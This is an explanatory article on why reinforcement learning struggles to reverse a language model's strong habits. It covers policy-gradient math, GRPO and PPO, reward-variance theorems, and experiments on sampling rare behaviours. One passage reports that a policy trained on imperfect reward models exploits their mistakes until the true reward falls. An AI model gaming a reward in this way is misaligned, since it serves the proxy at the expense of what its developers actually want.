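# Reversing a language model's existing behaviour by reinforcement learning

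## What does it mean to reverse a behaviour by reinforcement learning?

Reversing a behaviour by reinforcement learning means training a language model on scores for its own responses until a response it rarely gave becomes more likely than its habitual one. For example, a developer might want a model to correct a user's mistake instead of agreeing with the user, or to answer a question instead of continuing with more questions. Reinforcement learning is a standard tool for such changes, but it can only score responses that the model produces, and a model with a strong habit rarely produces a different response.

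### Probabilities over responses

A language model takes in a text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible response. It builds the response from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one after another. At each position the network computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

probability of token k = exp(z_k) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j)

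The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to one. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by e, about 2.7. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Researchers call the resulting distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines it as a probability distribution over possible completions of a prompt.

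Softmax never returns exactly zero, so every response has some probability. Saying that a model "never" gives an answer means that the answer is too rare to appear in as many samples as a developer could practically draw. Any exact wording is also improbable. For example, a response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 1 in 10^30. A habit is therefore usually a kind of response, such as agreeing or refusing, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all wordings of that kind.

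### Where habits come from and how developers change them

A model acquires its first behaviours in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Verma (2026) points out in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that a freshly pretrained model asked for the capital of France may respond by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because quiz questions tend to come in lists. Lambert gives a real example. Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model from Meta, was given a sentence to continue about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, federal funding for religious charities and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gave the name and the dates of the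 two terms, then stopped.

That further training comes in two main forms. In supervised finetuning, the developer trains the model to imitate example responses. For a prompt x and an example response y, the training loss is −ln π(y | x), where π is the policy, so the loss falls as the example becomes more probable. Reinforcement learning needs no example responses, because the model writes its own and a reward function gives each one a number. The reward function may be a program that checks a mathematical answer, or a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. The aim is to maximise the expected reward, which is the average reward over all possible responses, weighted by how likely the model is to write each one.

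### One policy-gradient step

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses a policy gradient, a method that raises or lowers the probability of sampled responses according to their reward. Its formula follows in two lines. The expected reward for a prompt is the sum of π(y) r(y) over all responses y, where r is the reward. The gradient of π(y), the direction in which to move the network's weights so as to raise it, equals π(y) times the gradient of ln π(y). Hence

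gradient of expected reward = sum over y of π(y) · r(y) · gradient of ln π(y)

The factor π(y) makes this an average over the model's own responses. A real model has too many possible responses to compute the full sum, but sampling responses from the model gives an estimate.

In each training step, the model samples several responses to one prompt, and the reward function scores them. In an example from Verma, four attempts at a mathematics question score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The algorithm subtracts the average, 0.5, from each score. The result, called the advantage, is +0.5 for the two correct attempts and −0.5 for the two wrong ones. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable. The updated model writes the responses for the next step.

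Subtracting a baseline, such as an average, from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled response. This is because the probabilities of all possible responses always sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero, and so is any constant multiple of it. Lambert explains that subtracting the baseline reduces the noise in the gradient estimate, which is considerable when most rewards are either zero or one.

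The two most common algorithms differ mainly in where they get this baseline. PPO (proximal policy optimization), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, normally uses a learned value function, a network that predicts how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), notes that this network is typically about as large as the model in training and so takes a lot of memory. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in that paper's experiments) and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. It then divides each reward's difference from that average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so Verma's four attempts get advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1.

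Both algorithms also limit how far one batch can move the policy. They divide each token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote the response, and they stop rewarding further movement once this ratio leaves a narrow band around 1. Schulman and colleagues got their best results with a band of 20% either way, which puts the upper edge at 0.12% for a token that started at 0.1%.

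### A habit at 99.9%

Suppose a model has only two possible responses to a prompt, each one token long. At the start of training, it gives the habitual answer with probability 0.999 and the wanted answer with probability p = 0.001. The wanted answer earns a reward of 1 and the habitual answer earns 0.

In a simplified example with two possible answers, a model that gives its habitual answer 99.9% of the time assigns that answer a logit ln 999, or about 6.9, higher than the wanted answer's. Reversing the behaviour means closing that gap and raising the wanted answer's logit slightly above the habitual one's. Making the wanted answer 99.9% likely would take a total shift of about 13.8. Real models have countless possible responses to each prompt, and their logits come from shared weights, so a change on one prompt affects others.

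Supervised finetuning handles this case easily. The developer writes the wanted answer, and the loss on it is −ln 0.001, about 6.9. The gradient that raises the answer's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the answer. This gives 0.999, close to the maximum of 1, and the gradient would be only slightly larger if p were one in a billion. The model never has to produce the answer itself, because the developer supplies it and the calculation needs only p.

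Reinforcement learning can't reinforce a wanted answer until the model samples one. If the probability p of a wanted answer is 0.001 and GRPO uses groups of 64, the chance that a group contains no wanted answer is 0.999 to the power of 64, or about 94%. Every reward in such a group is 0, as is the average, so every advantage is 0 and the group doesn't change the weights. The other 6% of groups, about one in 16, mostly contain a single wanted answer, and the update toward it is large. After division by the standard deviation, the wanted answer has an advantage of about +7.9, against −0.13 for each of the 63 habitual ones. If p were one in a million, only about one group in 15,600 would contain a wanted answer.

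PPO's baseline makes only a small difference. A perfectly accurate value function would predict a reward of 0.001 for this prompt, so each habitual answer would have an advantage of −0.001 and would produce some gradient. But the softmax shrinks the gradient from an answer this probable, so the gradient on each logit would be about one millionth, compared with 0.999 in supervised finetuning.

In an extreme case of this problem, Verma's first training run stayed at a reward of exactly zero for 156 steps because the model could not yet make a passable attempt at the task, so every attempt scored the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a model that solves 10% of its mathematics problems might reach 80% through reinforcement learning, while a model that solves none will make no progress. These figures are illustrative, not measured. Most habits worth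 reversing fall between those cases, with the model already producing the wanted behaviour, but rarely.

### Reversal is not unlearning

Reversal differs from machine unlearning, which aims to make a model forget. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues for a strict definition of unlearning, under which it succeeds if the resulting model is indistinguishable, exactly or approximately, from one trained from scratch on the same data without a precisely specified part, the forget set. Reversal is instead judged by how often the model gives each kind of response, which a developer can check by sampling.

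Reversing a behaviour can go further than unlearning or stop short of it. A model that learns to say "I don't know" to every question about a set of documents has completely reversed its behaviour, but it may differ a good deal from a model that never saw the documents, which might still get some answers partly right from other sources. But a developer who reverses a habit often does not want to erase anything. For example, a model that now answers questions about capitals should still be able to write a geography quiz on request. Many habits also have no identifiable forget set. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) observe in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that facts and capabilities may derive from unknown training records, and a tendency to agree with people presumably comes from a very large number of them.

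Researchers use "unlearning" more loosely than Yoon and colleagues would like. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) sort unlearning methods by whether they aim to remove knowledge inside the model or only to suppress its effects on behaviour. Xu and colleagues distinguish suppression, which blocks an output but may leave its source recoverable, from knowledge editing, which replaces one association with another, and from parametric unlearning, which tries to remove the target by changing the weights. They add that refusal alone does not show that the target has been removed. Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but a reward for responses does not specify what should remain inside the model. It takes separate experiments to find out whether a reversed behaviour is gone or only suppressed, so that another prompt or a little more training could bring it back.

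### The prediction that reversal should fail

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) raised the difficulty in its current form in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. They expected training on rewards to be ineffective in two common situations, when the aim is to reverse an existing behaviour of the model and when the task's texts look unlike the pretraining data. They reasoned that in both situations, there are some prompts for which the pretrained model gives noticeable probability only to responses that earn roughly the same poor reward, so its output gives no indication of a better one.

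Razin and colleagues mostly predicted this for reversal rather than testing it. They tested their theory on GPT-2 and T5-base, which are tiny by present standards, using a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks such as describing a table in a sentence. Their closest test of reversal retrained small classifiers towards labels that had been missing from the classifiers' first training. Later evidence on larger models and real habits is mixed enough that the parts of the prediction need to be examined separately.

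Three obstacles could prevent reinforcement learning from reversing a behaviour. First, the training signal may be too weak. Razin and colleagues proved that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero when nearly all of the model's responses earn the same reward, even if that reward is low. Second, a training run samples a limited number of responses, so it may include too few successful ones. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) found that small models failed to learn a useful action when too few groups of responses were likely to contain a success with it. Third, reinforcement learning favours policies close to the starting model. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that it tends to arrive at such a policy even when many others solve the new task, but a policy that reverses a behaviour the model shows 99.9%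 of the time must be far from the original.

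## Why does the learning signal shrink when nearly every answer earns the same reward?

A policy gradient depends on differences between rewards, so when nearly every response to a prompt earns the same reward, the update is close to zero. The signal is equally weak whether the model almost always fails or almost always succeeds.

The reward spread measures these differences as the standard deviation of the reward over the model's responses to one prompt. If the wanted behaviour has probability p and earns 1, and everything else earns 0, the spread is √(p(1−p)), which is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and about 0.03 when p is 0.001.

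The spread of rewards can be small even when the responses vary a lot. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake in a thousand equally likely wordings, and the reward function gives every one a reward of 0, so the rewards have no spread. Earlier work had shown that the gradient vanishes for a policy that almost always produces the same output. Razin and colleagues considered that case rare in language models and proved a more general result, which also covers the example above.

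### The theorem and its proof

The theorem holds for any single prompt, with rewards between −1 and 1:

size of the expected gradient ≤ 6 × L × γ × (reward spread)^(2/3)

Here L is the length of the response in tokens. The term γ is the largest factor by which a small change in the network's weights can change the logits, at any position in any response. It comes from the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. The average reward does not appear in the bound.

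The proof separates responses whose rewards lie within a distance c of the average from those whose rewards lie farther away. Chebyshev's inequality limits the total probability of the farther group to at most spread²/c². Each response in that group may have a large effect on the weights, but they are rare, so together they contribute at most 4Lγ × spread²/c² to the gradient.

The proof then replaces those outlying rewards with the average, which leaves every reward within c of it. With softmax, the gradient on a token's logit is the token's probability times the change in average reward from picking that token. That change is now at most 2c, so this part contributes at most 2Lγc. Setting c equal to spread^(2/3) makes both parts proportional to spread^(2/3), and their coefficients, 4 and 2, add up to 6.

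A shorter argument gives a tighter bound. Subtracting the average reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so the gradient is the average of (reward − average reward) times the gradient of ln π(y). The first factor's average size is at most the spread, and the second factor is never larger than 2Lγ, so the gradient is at most 2Lγ × spread. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) uses a similar bound to argue for training learned cost functions to have high variance. These are all upper bounds, however, so a large spread doesn't guarantee a large gradient, even though a small spread guarantees a small one.

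The gradient shrinks even faster when the policy's logits are linear in the weights and each prompt has exactly one correct answer. For this case, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that the gradient is at most proportional to the variance of the reward, which is the spread squared. In the two-answer model, if p is 0.001 and the two logits are themselves the weights, the gradient is 0.0014. The original theorem limits it to 0.6, the shorter argument to 0.063, and the bound of Ge and colleagues to 0.002.

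### Why PPO and Adam do not remove the problem

PPO maximises a clipped objective instead of the expected reward, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Razin and colleagues proved that PPO's gradient differs from the gradient of the expected reward by at most 12Lγ/δ times the total variation distance between the current policy and the policy that generated the samples. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of responses, and δ is the distance from 1 to either edge of the clipping band. The two policies are identical at the start of each round of PPO, so the gradients are too, and the distance between the policies usually stays small during the round. A similar bound holds when PPO uses a KL penalty instead of clipping.

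Adam, the standard optimiser for this kind of training, only partly compensates for small gradients. It divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's recent gradients, so small gradients don't necessarily produce small steps. But Adam rescales the gradient of a whole batch of prompts, not each prompt's gradient separately. In the two-answer model, a prompt with p = 0.5 produces a gradient of 0.25 on the wanted answer's logit, and a prompt with p = 0.001 produces 0.001. Multiplying both by the same number leaves the first 250 times larger, so the first prompt mostly determines the update. A higher learning rate has the same limitation, and it did not help in the paper's experiments.

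This argument depends on the batch containing some high-spread prompts. If every prompt in a training set triggered the same strong habit, Adam could enlarge the whole gradient, but it would also enlarge the sampling noise, which may be far bigger than the signal when successes are rare.

### How long a reversal takes with two answers

The two-answer model is simple enough to solve exactly. The wanted answer earns 1 and the habitual one earns 0, so the expected reward equals p. Its derivative with respect to the wanted answer's logit is p(1−p), and with respect to the habitual answer's logit it is −p(1−p). If training follows the exact gradient in very small steps, the wanted logit gains on the habitual one at a rate of 2p(1−p). The probability p changes by p(1−p) for each unit of change in the logit gap. Multiplying the two gives

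dp/dt = 2p²(1−p)²

When p is small, it changes at a rate proportional to p². One factor of p comes from the policy gradient, which weights each response by its probability. The other comes from softmax: when a probability is small, a change in its logit produces a smaller change in the probability. Supervised finetuning has only the second factor. Its gradient on the wanted logit is 1−p, which gives dp/dt = 2p(1−p)².

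Integrating these equations gives the time until the two answers are equally likely, the point at which the behaviour reverses:

- reinforcement learning: ½ × (1/p − 1/(1−p)) + ln((1−p)/p)
- supervised finetuning: ½ × (ln((1−p)/p) + 2 − 1/(1−p))

Time here is measured as the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. When the wanted answer starts with a probability of 0.01, reinforcement learning takes about 54 units of time and supervised finetuning takes about 2.8. When it starts at 0.001, they take 506 and 4. Making the wanted answer ten times rarer therefore makes reinforcement learning almost ten times slower, but adds only about one unit to supervised finetuning.

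Raising p from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 250 of the 506 units of time, while raising it from 10% to 50% takes fewer than seven. A plot of the reward would look flat for most of the run and then rise steeply, so a developer who stopped early could easily conclude that the model could not learn.

Razin and colleagues proved the same contrast for a somewhat broader case, a linear classifier with any number of labels. They assumed that the inputs are orthonormal, so training on one input doesn't affect the others, and that all the wrong labels start out equally likely. Reinforcement learning then takes Ω(1/spread²) time to make the correct label the most likely one, which means the time grows at least as fast as 1/spread². Supervised finetuning takes O(ln(1/spread)) time, which grows no faster than the logarithm of 1/spread. With two labels and one training example, their exact formula gives 253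 units from p = 0.001, half of the 506 above, because they used rewards of 1 and −1, which doubled the gradient.

Developers choose a separate learning rate for each of the two methods, so the ratio of 506 to 4 is a poor guide to real training times. The growth in each method's training time as p falls is more informative, because changing the learning rate multiplies all of that method's training times by the same factor. The calculation also leaves out the effect of sharing weights between prompts, as real networks do. If the wanted behaviour is already common on some prompts, learning there may raise p on others.

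### What changes when GRPO divides by the spread

GRPO partly offsets the shrinkage by dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out the effect for rewards of 0 and 1. In the ideal case of very large groups, GRPO divides the gradient of the success probability p by √(p(1−p)). The result is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, so GRPO in effect maximises that function instead of p itself.

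In the two-answer model, this division raises the gradient on the wanted logit at p = 0.001 from 0.001 to about 0.032. The time to reach 50% becomes (1−2p)/√(p(1−p)), which is roughly 1/√p when p is small. The table compares the three methods in the same time units as before.

| Starting probability | Plain policy gradient | GRPO with very large groups | Supervised finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
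| 0.01 | 54 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.001 | 506 | 32 | 4.0 |
| 0.000001 | about 500,000 | 1,000 | 7.4 |

So GRPO still slows down as the wanted answer gets rarer, but much less than a plain policy gradient does. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by adding up the advantages in a batch. The successes and the failures each receive a total weight proportional to √(p(1−p)), which falls to zero as the success rate p does. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) also finds that the gradient vanishes as a prompt's success rate approaches 0 or 1.

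The GRPO column is also calculated as if every group gave an accurate estimate of the spread. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that real groups are finite, and that implementations typically skip a prompt when all of its sampled responses earn the same reward. Some variants of GRPO, such as Dr. GRPO, leave out the division by the spread. According to *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026), the result is the plain gradient of p, multiplied by (G−1)/G for groups of G responses. The second column of the table therefore applies to these variants.

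The practical benefit of the division is less clear. Ge and colleagues interpret it as giving each prompt its own step size, which is larger where the spread is small. They compared versions of the algorithm on two sets of mathematics problems. Dividing by each prompt's own spread worked better for models with 1.5 billion parameters, mainly in a middle phase of training when the spread varied a lot between prompts. At 7 billion parameters, they found no statistically significant difference between the versions. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer one rescaling over another.

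### Low-spread prompts in the GRUE benchmark

The mathematics shows that a small spread in rewards is harmful, but not how often it occurs. Razin and colleagues looked for small spreads in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets for reinforcement learning. They used GPT-2 for the dialogue and film-review datasets and T5-base for the other five. They sampled ten responses from the pretrained model for each of up to 5,000 training prompts per dataset, and computed the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt. They then trained one copy of the model with PPO and another with supervised finetuning on reference answers.

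In three of the seven datasets, many prompts had responses that almost all earned the same low reward. These datasets were NarrativeQA, in which the model answers questions about a text, ToTTo, in which it describes a table in one sentence, and CommonGen, in which it writes a sentence from given words. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the pretrained model often continued the input text instead of doing the task, just as a pretrained model can answer a question with more questions. If no natural continuation resembled the desired answer, all the likely responses scored about equally badly.

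The table gives the average reward on the training prompts before and after each kind of training. The last two columns give the correlation, across prompts, between the spread before training and how much the average reward changed. The datasets use different reward functions, so rewards in different rows are not comparable.

| Dataset | Reward before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised finetuning | Correlation, reinforcement learning | Correlation, supervised finetuning |
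|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.493 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| ToTTo | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.305 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| CommonGen | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.224 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| IWSLT 2017 (translation) | 0.175 | 0.239 | 0.226 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (summaries) | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.279 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| DailyDialog (conversation) | 0.191 | 0.224 | 0.189 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.880 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

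The NarrativeQA results fit the theory best. Reinforcement learning did not improve the average reward, while supervised finetuning more than quadrupled it. Reinforcement learning tended to change the reward on prompts with a larger spread, whereas supervised finetuning changed it almost regardless of spread. On IMDB, the correlation between spread and change in reward is the same for both methods. This doesn't count against the theory, because most low-spread prompts there already had a high reward, so neither method had much to change.

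The other rows fit the theory less well. Reinforcement learning quadrupled the reward on ToTTo but left it far below what supervised finetuning achieved. CommonGen had many low-spread prompts but only a weak correlation, and the highest correlation outside IMDB came from translation, where reinforcement learning did well. A comparison between datasets supports the theory more clearly. Razin and colleagues took the tenth percentile of the spread in each dataset, excluding prompts whose reward was already close to the maximum. The lower this percentile was, the worse reinforcement learning did relative to supervised finetuning. The pattern also held for the first, fifth and fifteenth percentiles, and for NLPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm.

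These correlations do not prove that small gradients caused the poor results. Supervised finetuning had an advantage on most of these datasets because it trained on reference answers and the reward measured overlap with them. Reinforcement learning also had to find good responses by sampling from an enormous number of possibilities. When a prompt's rewards vary little, good responses are usually rare, so the model may have failed because it never found one.

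### Tests that rule out poor sampling

To separate these explanations, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks, where a model has so few possible answers that a computer can calculate the exact expected gradient. This calculation needs no sampling and includes the wanted answer in every update, however improbable that answer is. If reinforcement learning still stalls, sampling can't be the reason.

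The test used three combinations of model and data: a small fully connected network on MNIST (handwritten digits), the image network ResNet18 on CIFAR10 (small photographs), and the language model BERT-mini on STS-B (pairs of sentences with similarity ratings). In the first phase, each example had several correct labels, five for the images and three for the sentence pairs, and the model learned to spread its probability about evenly over them. In the second phase, each example had only one correct label, which earned a reward of 1, while every other label earned −1. For 90% of the examples, the new label was one of the old ones. For the other 10%, it was a label the model had learned to avoid in the first phase, so nearly all of the model's probability was on labels that earned −1.

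Reinforcement learning quickly reached a high reward on the 90% of examples, but not on the 10% with low reward spread, even after 5,000 passes through the data. Supervised finetuning soon reached the maximum reward on both groups. These runs used Adam, and ordinary gradient descent did even worse on the low-spread examples. Changing the learning rate made no noticeable difference.

In another version, a wrong label on the low-spread examples earned 0.5 instead of −1. The model now started with a fairly high average reward on these examples, and it stalled in the same way. This agrees with the theorem, which does not involve the average reward. However, the change also reduced the reward gap between a right and a wrong answer from 2 to 0.5, which by itself makes the gradient smaller.

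This is the paper's strongest experimental evidence that the weak gradient is an obstacle in its own right, but it is also close to a worst case. The researchers chose the labels at random, so learning the right label for one image gave the network no information about the others. Real habits usually follow a pattern. A model that learns to correct users' mistakes in arithmetic may become more likely to correct their mistakes in history, and these experiments did not allow for that kind of generalization.

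The experiments also do not show how common the problem is today. GPT-2 and T5-base had not been trained to follow instructions, and when the spread of rewards on a prompt was low, it was largely because the models did not attempt the task. A current chat model does attempt it, so a developer would have to measure the spread again for each habit and each reward function. Razin and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested larger models or rewards learned from human feedback.

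### Reward models that barely separate responses

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied reward models, which are networks that learn to predict which responses people prefer. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it puts in the right order. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, so a reward model could rank a thousand responses perfectly while scoring them all between 0.500 and 0.501.

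The 2025 paper extends the earlier theorem from one gradient to a whole training run. It proves that when the variance of the reward is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so a gradient that starts small can't grow quickly. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount, whether measured by the true reward or the reward model's score, is at least proportional to the average variance to the power −1/3. The paper also proves, for a simplified policy with a separate logit for every response, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one.

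Their main experiment used Pythia-2.8B, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, with a strong existing reward model standing in for true human preferences. The researchers trained five reward models and built a sixth that ranked every pair correctly but gave scores that were close together. They normalised the scores and trained the language model against each reward model. The sixth had a variance of 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the other five, and it raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the data, variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the gain in the true reward. Accuracy alone correlated negatively with both, partly because the perfectly accurate sixth model was designed to make learning slow. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain in the true reward best,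 with a correlation of 0.94.

For the first couple of passes, training on some of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. In longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner with these models and could start to fall as the language model exploited their mistakes. The exact correlations are uncertain because there were only a handful of reward models, but the ordering fits the theory.

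When someone tries to reverse a habit, the spread of rewards therefore depends on the reward function as well as the policy. The paper also shows that a reward model can separate one language model's responses well and another's poorly. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant does not help, because it increases the variance but amplifies the noise in the gradient estimate equally. In preliminary experiments, it did not change the results.

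### When the spread is large but the wanted behaviour stays rare

A large spread does not guarantee that training moves towards the wanted behaviour, because the spread may come entirely from differences among other responses. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) compared two training runs that used exact gradients and whose reward functions differed only on a set of responses that the starting policy almost never gives. They proved that the two policies stay close for a period that depends on how improbable the set is. If the wanted behaviour is in that set, rewarding it makes almost no difference to the policy during that period.

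If the starting probability is one in a million, the two rewards differ by 1 and the tolerance is 1%, the guaranteed period lasts only about one of the time units used above, while the two-answer model needs roughly 500,000. The result is useful mainly because it applies to any number of responses, whatever rewards the others earn.

Shang and colleagues also showed that a mediocre response can take probability that should have gone to the best one. In their simulations, the best response earns 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the rest −1. Suppose a model that habitually agrees with the user gets these rewards for correcting the user, hedging and agreeing, respectively, and starts out hedging 10% of the time and correcting 0.1% of the time. The spread in rewards is large at first, about 0.54, and the model quickly learns to stop agreeing. But hedging is a hundred times more common than correcting,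 so its logit rises much faster. Soon nearly every response is a hedge that earns 0.8, and corrections still make up less than 1%. The spread has then collapsed, which delays learning to correct the user. Shang and colleagues proved that this kind of delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response starts out rare enough. Giving the mediocre response a low reward avoids the delay.

They found a similar effect when they trained a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, giving half the reward for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding it only for satisfying both let it learn both. But on some pairs of constraints with very different starting probabilities, the model learned both quickly with partial rewards and failed without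 them.

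## How often must the wanted behaviour appear before it can be learned?

Whether reinforcement learning can teach a behaviour depends on how often the behaviour appears and earns its reward over the whole training run. That depends on both its starting probability and the number of responses the developer can sample, so no fixed probability separates the behaviours that can be learned from those that cannot. In the most direct test so far, small models had about even odds of learning a rare action when about 35 groups of responses were expected to include a success with that action.

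This sampling obstacle comes on top of the small expected gradient, which would slow training even if every possible response were counted.

### Groups that teach nothing

When every response in a GRPO group earns the same reward, the rewards do not change the weights. A KL penalty may still change them, but it contains no information about which unsampled response would have earned more.

If the wanted behaviour has probability p, a group of N responses contains it at least once with probability

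1 − (1 − p)^N

At p = 0.001, the chance that a group contains at least one success is 1.6% for a group of 16 and 6.2% for a group of 64. The larger group is almost four times as likely to contain a success, but it requires four times as many responses. When successes are this rare, a developer who can sample only a fixed number of responses therefore gains nothing from larger groups.

A group also gives no training signal when every response succeeds. *EchoRL* (2026) calls both cases advantage degeneration and describes how all-success groups become more common as a model improves. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, trained two small Qwen models to call software tools and found that only about 20% of prompts gave any signal, often because all the sampled responses were already correct. In a reversal, the signal is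 therefore weak both when the wanted behaviour is rare and when it is nearly universal. Once the wanted behaviour reaches 99.9%, a group of 16 contains the old habit only 1.6% of the time, so training rarely penalises it.

In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) built a small game called ColorButton to show how a model can miss a response even when there are few to choose from. The model presses three coloured buttons in turn, choosing from two colours at the first step and three at each of the others, so there are 18 possible codes. One code is correct, and the model finds out only at the end whether it got the whole code right.

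Before training, the model strongly favoured green-blue-red and red-blue-green. When green-blue-red was the correct code, its success rate rose from 60% to 100% over eight updates with groups of 16. When the correct code was red-red-green, groups of 256 contained no successes, and the success rate stayed at zero.

The model sampled each attempt independently and mostly repeated the codes it was already most likely to produce, and the failed groups did not change its weights. Picking codes uniformly at random would have had only about a one in two million chance of missing the correct one 256 times in a row, and ruling out each failed code would have found it within 18 attempts.

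The two runs differed in group size as well as in the code, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the code, although the larger groups should have helped the run that failed. Gou and colleagues point out that the model might have learned red-red-green after a single success. The 256 failures in a row show only that the code's probability was probably below about 1.2%, and a longer run might still have produced a success.

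### A puzzle with a known habit

With an ordinary pretrained model, nobody knows how often the training data showed the wanted behaviour. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues avoided this problem by writing all of the data. Their models play short text games in which a tool, such as a key, normally removes an obstacle, such as a locked chest. The key works 80% of the time. In a small share of games, 5% for the rule used in the main tests, the lock has changed, so the key never works and another tool, such as a hammer, opens the chest. A failed attempt looks the same in both cases, so a single failure may just be bad luck.

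After k failures of the key, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the lock has changed:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k)

The probability that the lock has changed is 21% after the key fails once, 57% after two failures and 87% after three. With one attempt left, the hammer works if the lock has changed, and the key works 80% of the time if it has not. The hammer is therefore the better choice once the probability of a changed lock passes 0.8/1.8, or about 44%. An ideal player switches to the hammer after the key fails twice.

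The researchers generated 9 million games for each training corpus and trained small GPT models on them from scratch. Most of the models had 10.7 million parameters. In the first version, the player switched tools with exactly the probability that the lock had changed, and the models copied this behaviour closely. GRPO then made them more decisive. The probability of choosing the hammer fell from 22% to 10% after one failure and rose from 56% to 77% after two. Training weakened the habit of using the key where switching brought more reward, even though most rewards overall came from using the key.

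In the next version, the researchers strengthened the habit by mixing in games by a player who kept trying the key until it had failed four times, which was too late to help. Depending on the mixture, between 1 in 23 and 1 in 23,000 of the corpus's decisions after two failures used the hammer. The models reproduced these frequencies, so they tried the key a third time in about 96% to more than 99.99% of cases. The researchers then trained ten models at each level with groups of 4, 16 and 64, using 102,400 attempts per run.

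| How often the corpus showed the hammer after two failures | Runs that learned to switch |
|---|---|
| 1 in 23 | 21 of 30 |
| About 1 in 115 | 10 of 30 |
| 1 in 232 or rarer | 0 of 90 |

When the wanted behaviour appeared 1 time in 23, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch with groups of 4, as did 9 of 10 with groups of 16, but only 3 of 10 did with groups of 64. When it appeared 1 time in 232 or less often, training strengthened the habit. It cut the hammer's small probability by between a quarter and a half, because using the key was still rewarded in games where the lock had not changed.

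The model usually learned to switch tools on either all nine of the tested pairs of obstacles and tools or none of them. It learned to switch on none in 138 of the 210 runs, on all nine in 53, and on some in the other 19. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that the models had one shared mechanism for trying the other tool after a failure, so a success on any one obstacle strengthened that mechanism for every obstacle. They did not look inside the models to check. If real habits work this way, the starting probability of the wanted behaviour on the hardest prompts matters less than it seems, because successes on easier prompts can carry over.

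### Counting successful groups

The researchers found that they could predict which runs would succeed before training began. For each problem, they used the starting model to compute q, the probability that one attempt would switch to the hammer at the right time and win. They then added up the chance of at least one such win over all the groups in the run:

expected successful groups, D = sum over groups of (1 − (1 − q)^N)

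They fitted a curve to 400 runs. In a slightly rearranged form, it is

chance of learning to switch ≈ 1 − exp(−(D/45)^1.5)

This gives a 10% chance with about 10 expected successful groups, 50% with about 35 and 90% with about 80.

If each successful group had an independent chance of setting off the change, the exponent would be 1. The higher value suggests that successes build on one another, so that 40 in one run are more likely to set off the change than 20 in each of two runs. An experiment with restarts supports this. When the researchers used a fixed budget for one continuous run, 9 of 10 models learned to switch. When they split it into two, four or eight fresh starts, the number that learned in at least one of them fell to 7, 5 and 3. Continuing a failed run worked in 21 of 30 cases. A developer who sees a flat reward curve may therefore do better to continue the run than to start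 again.

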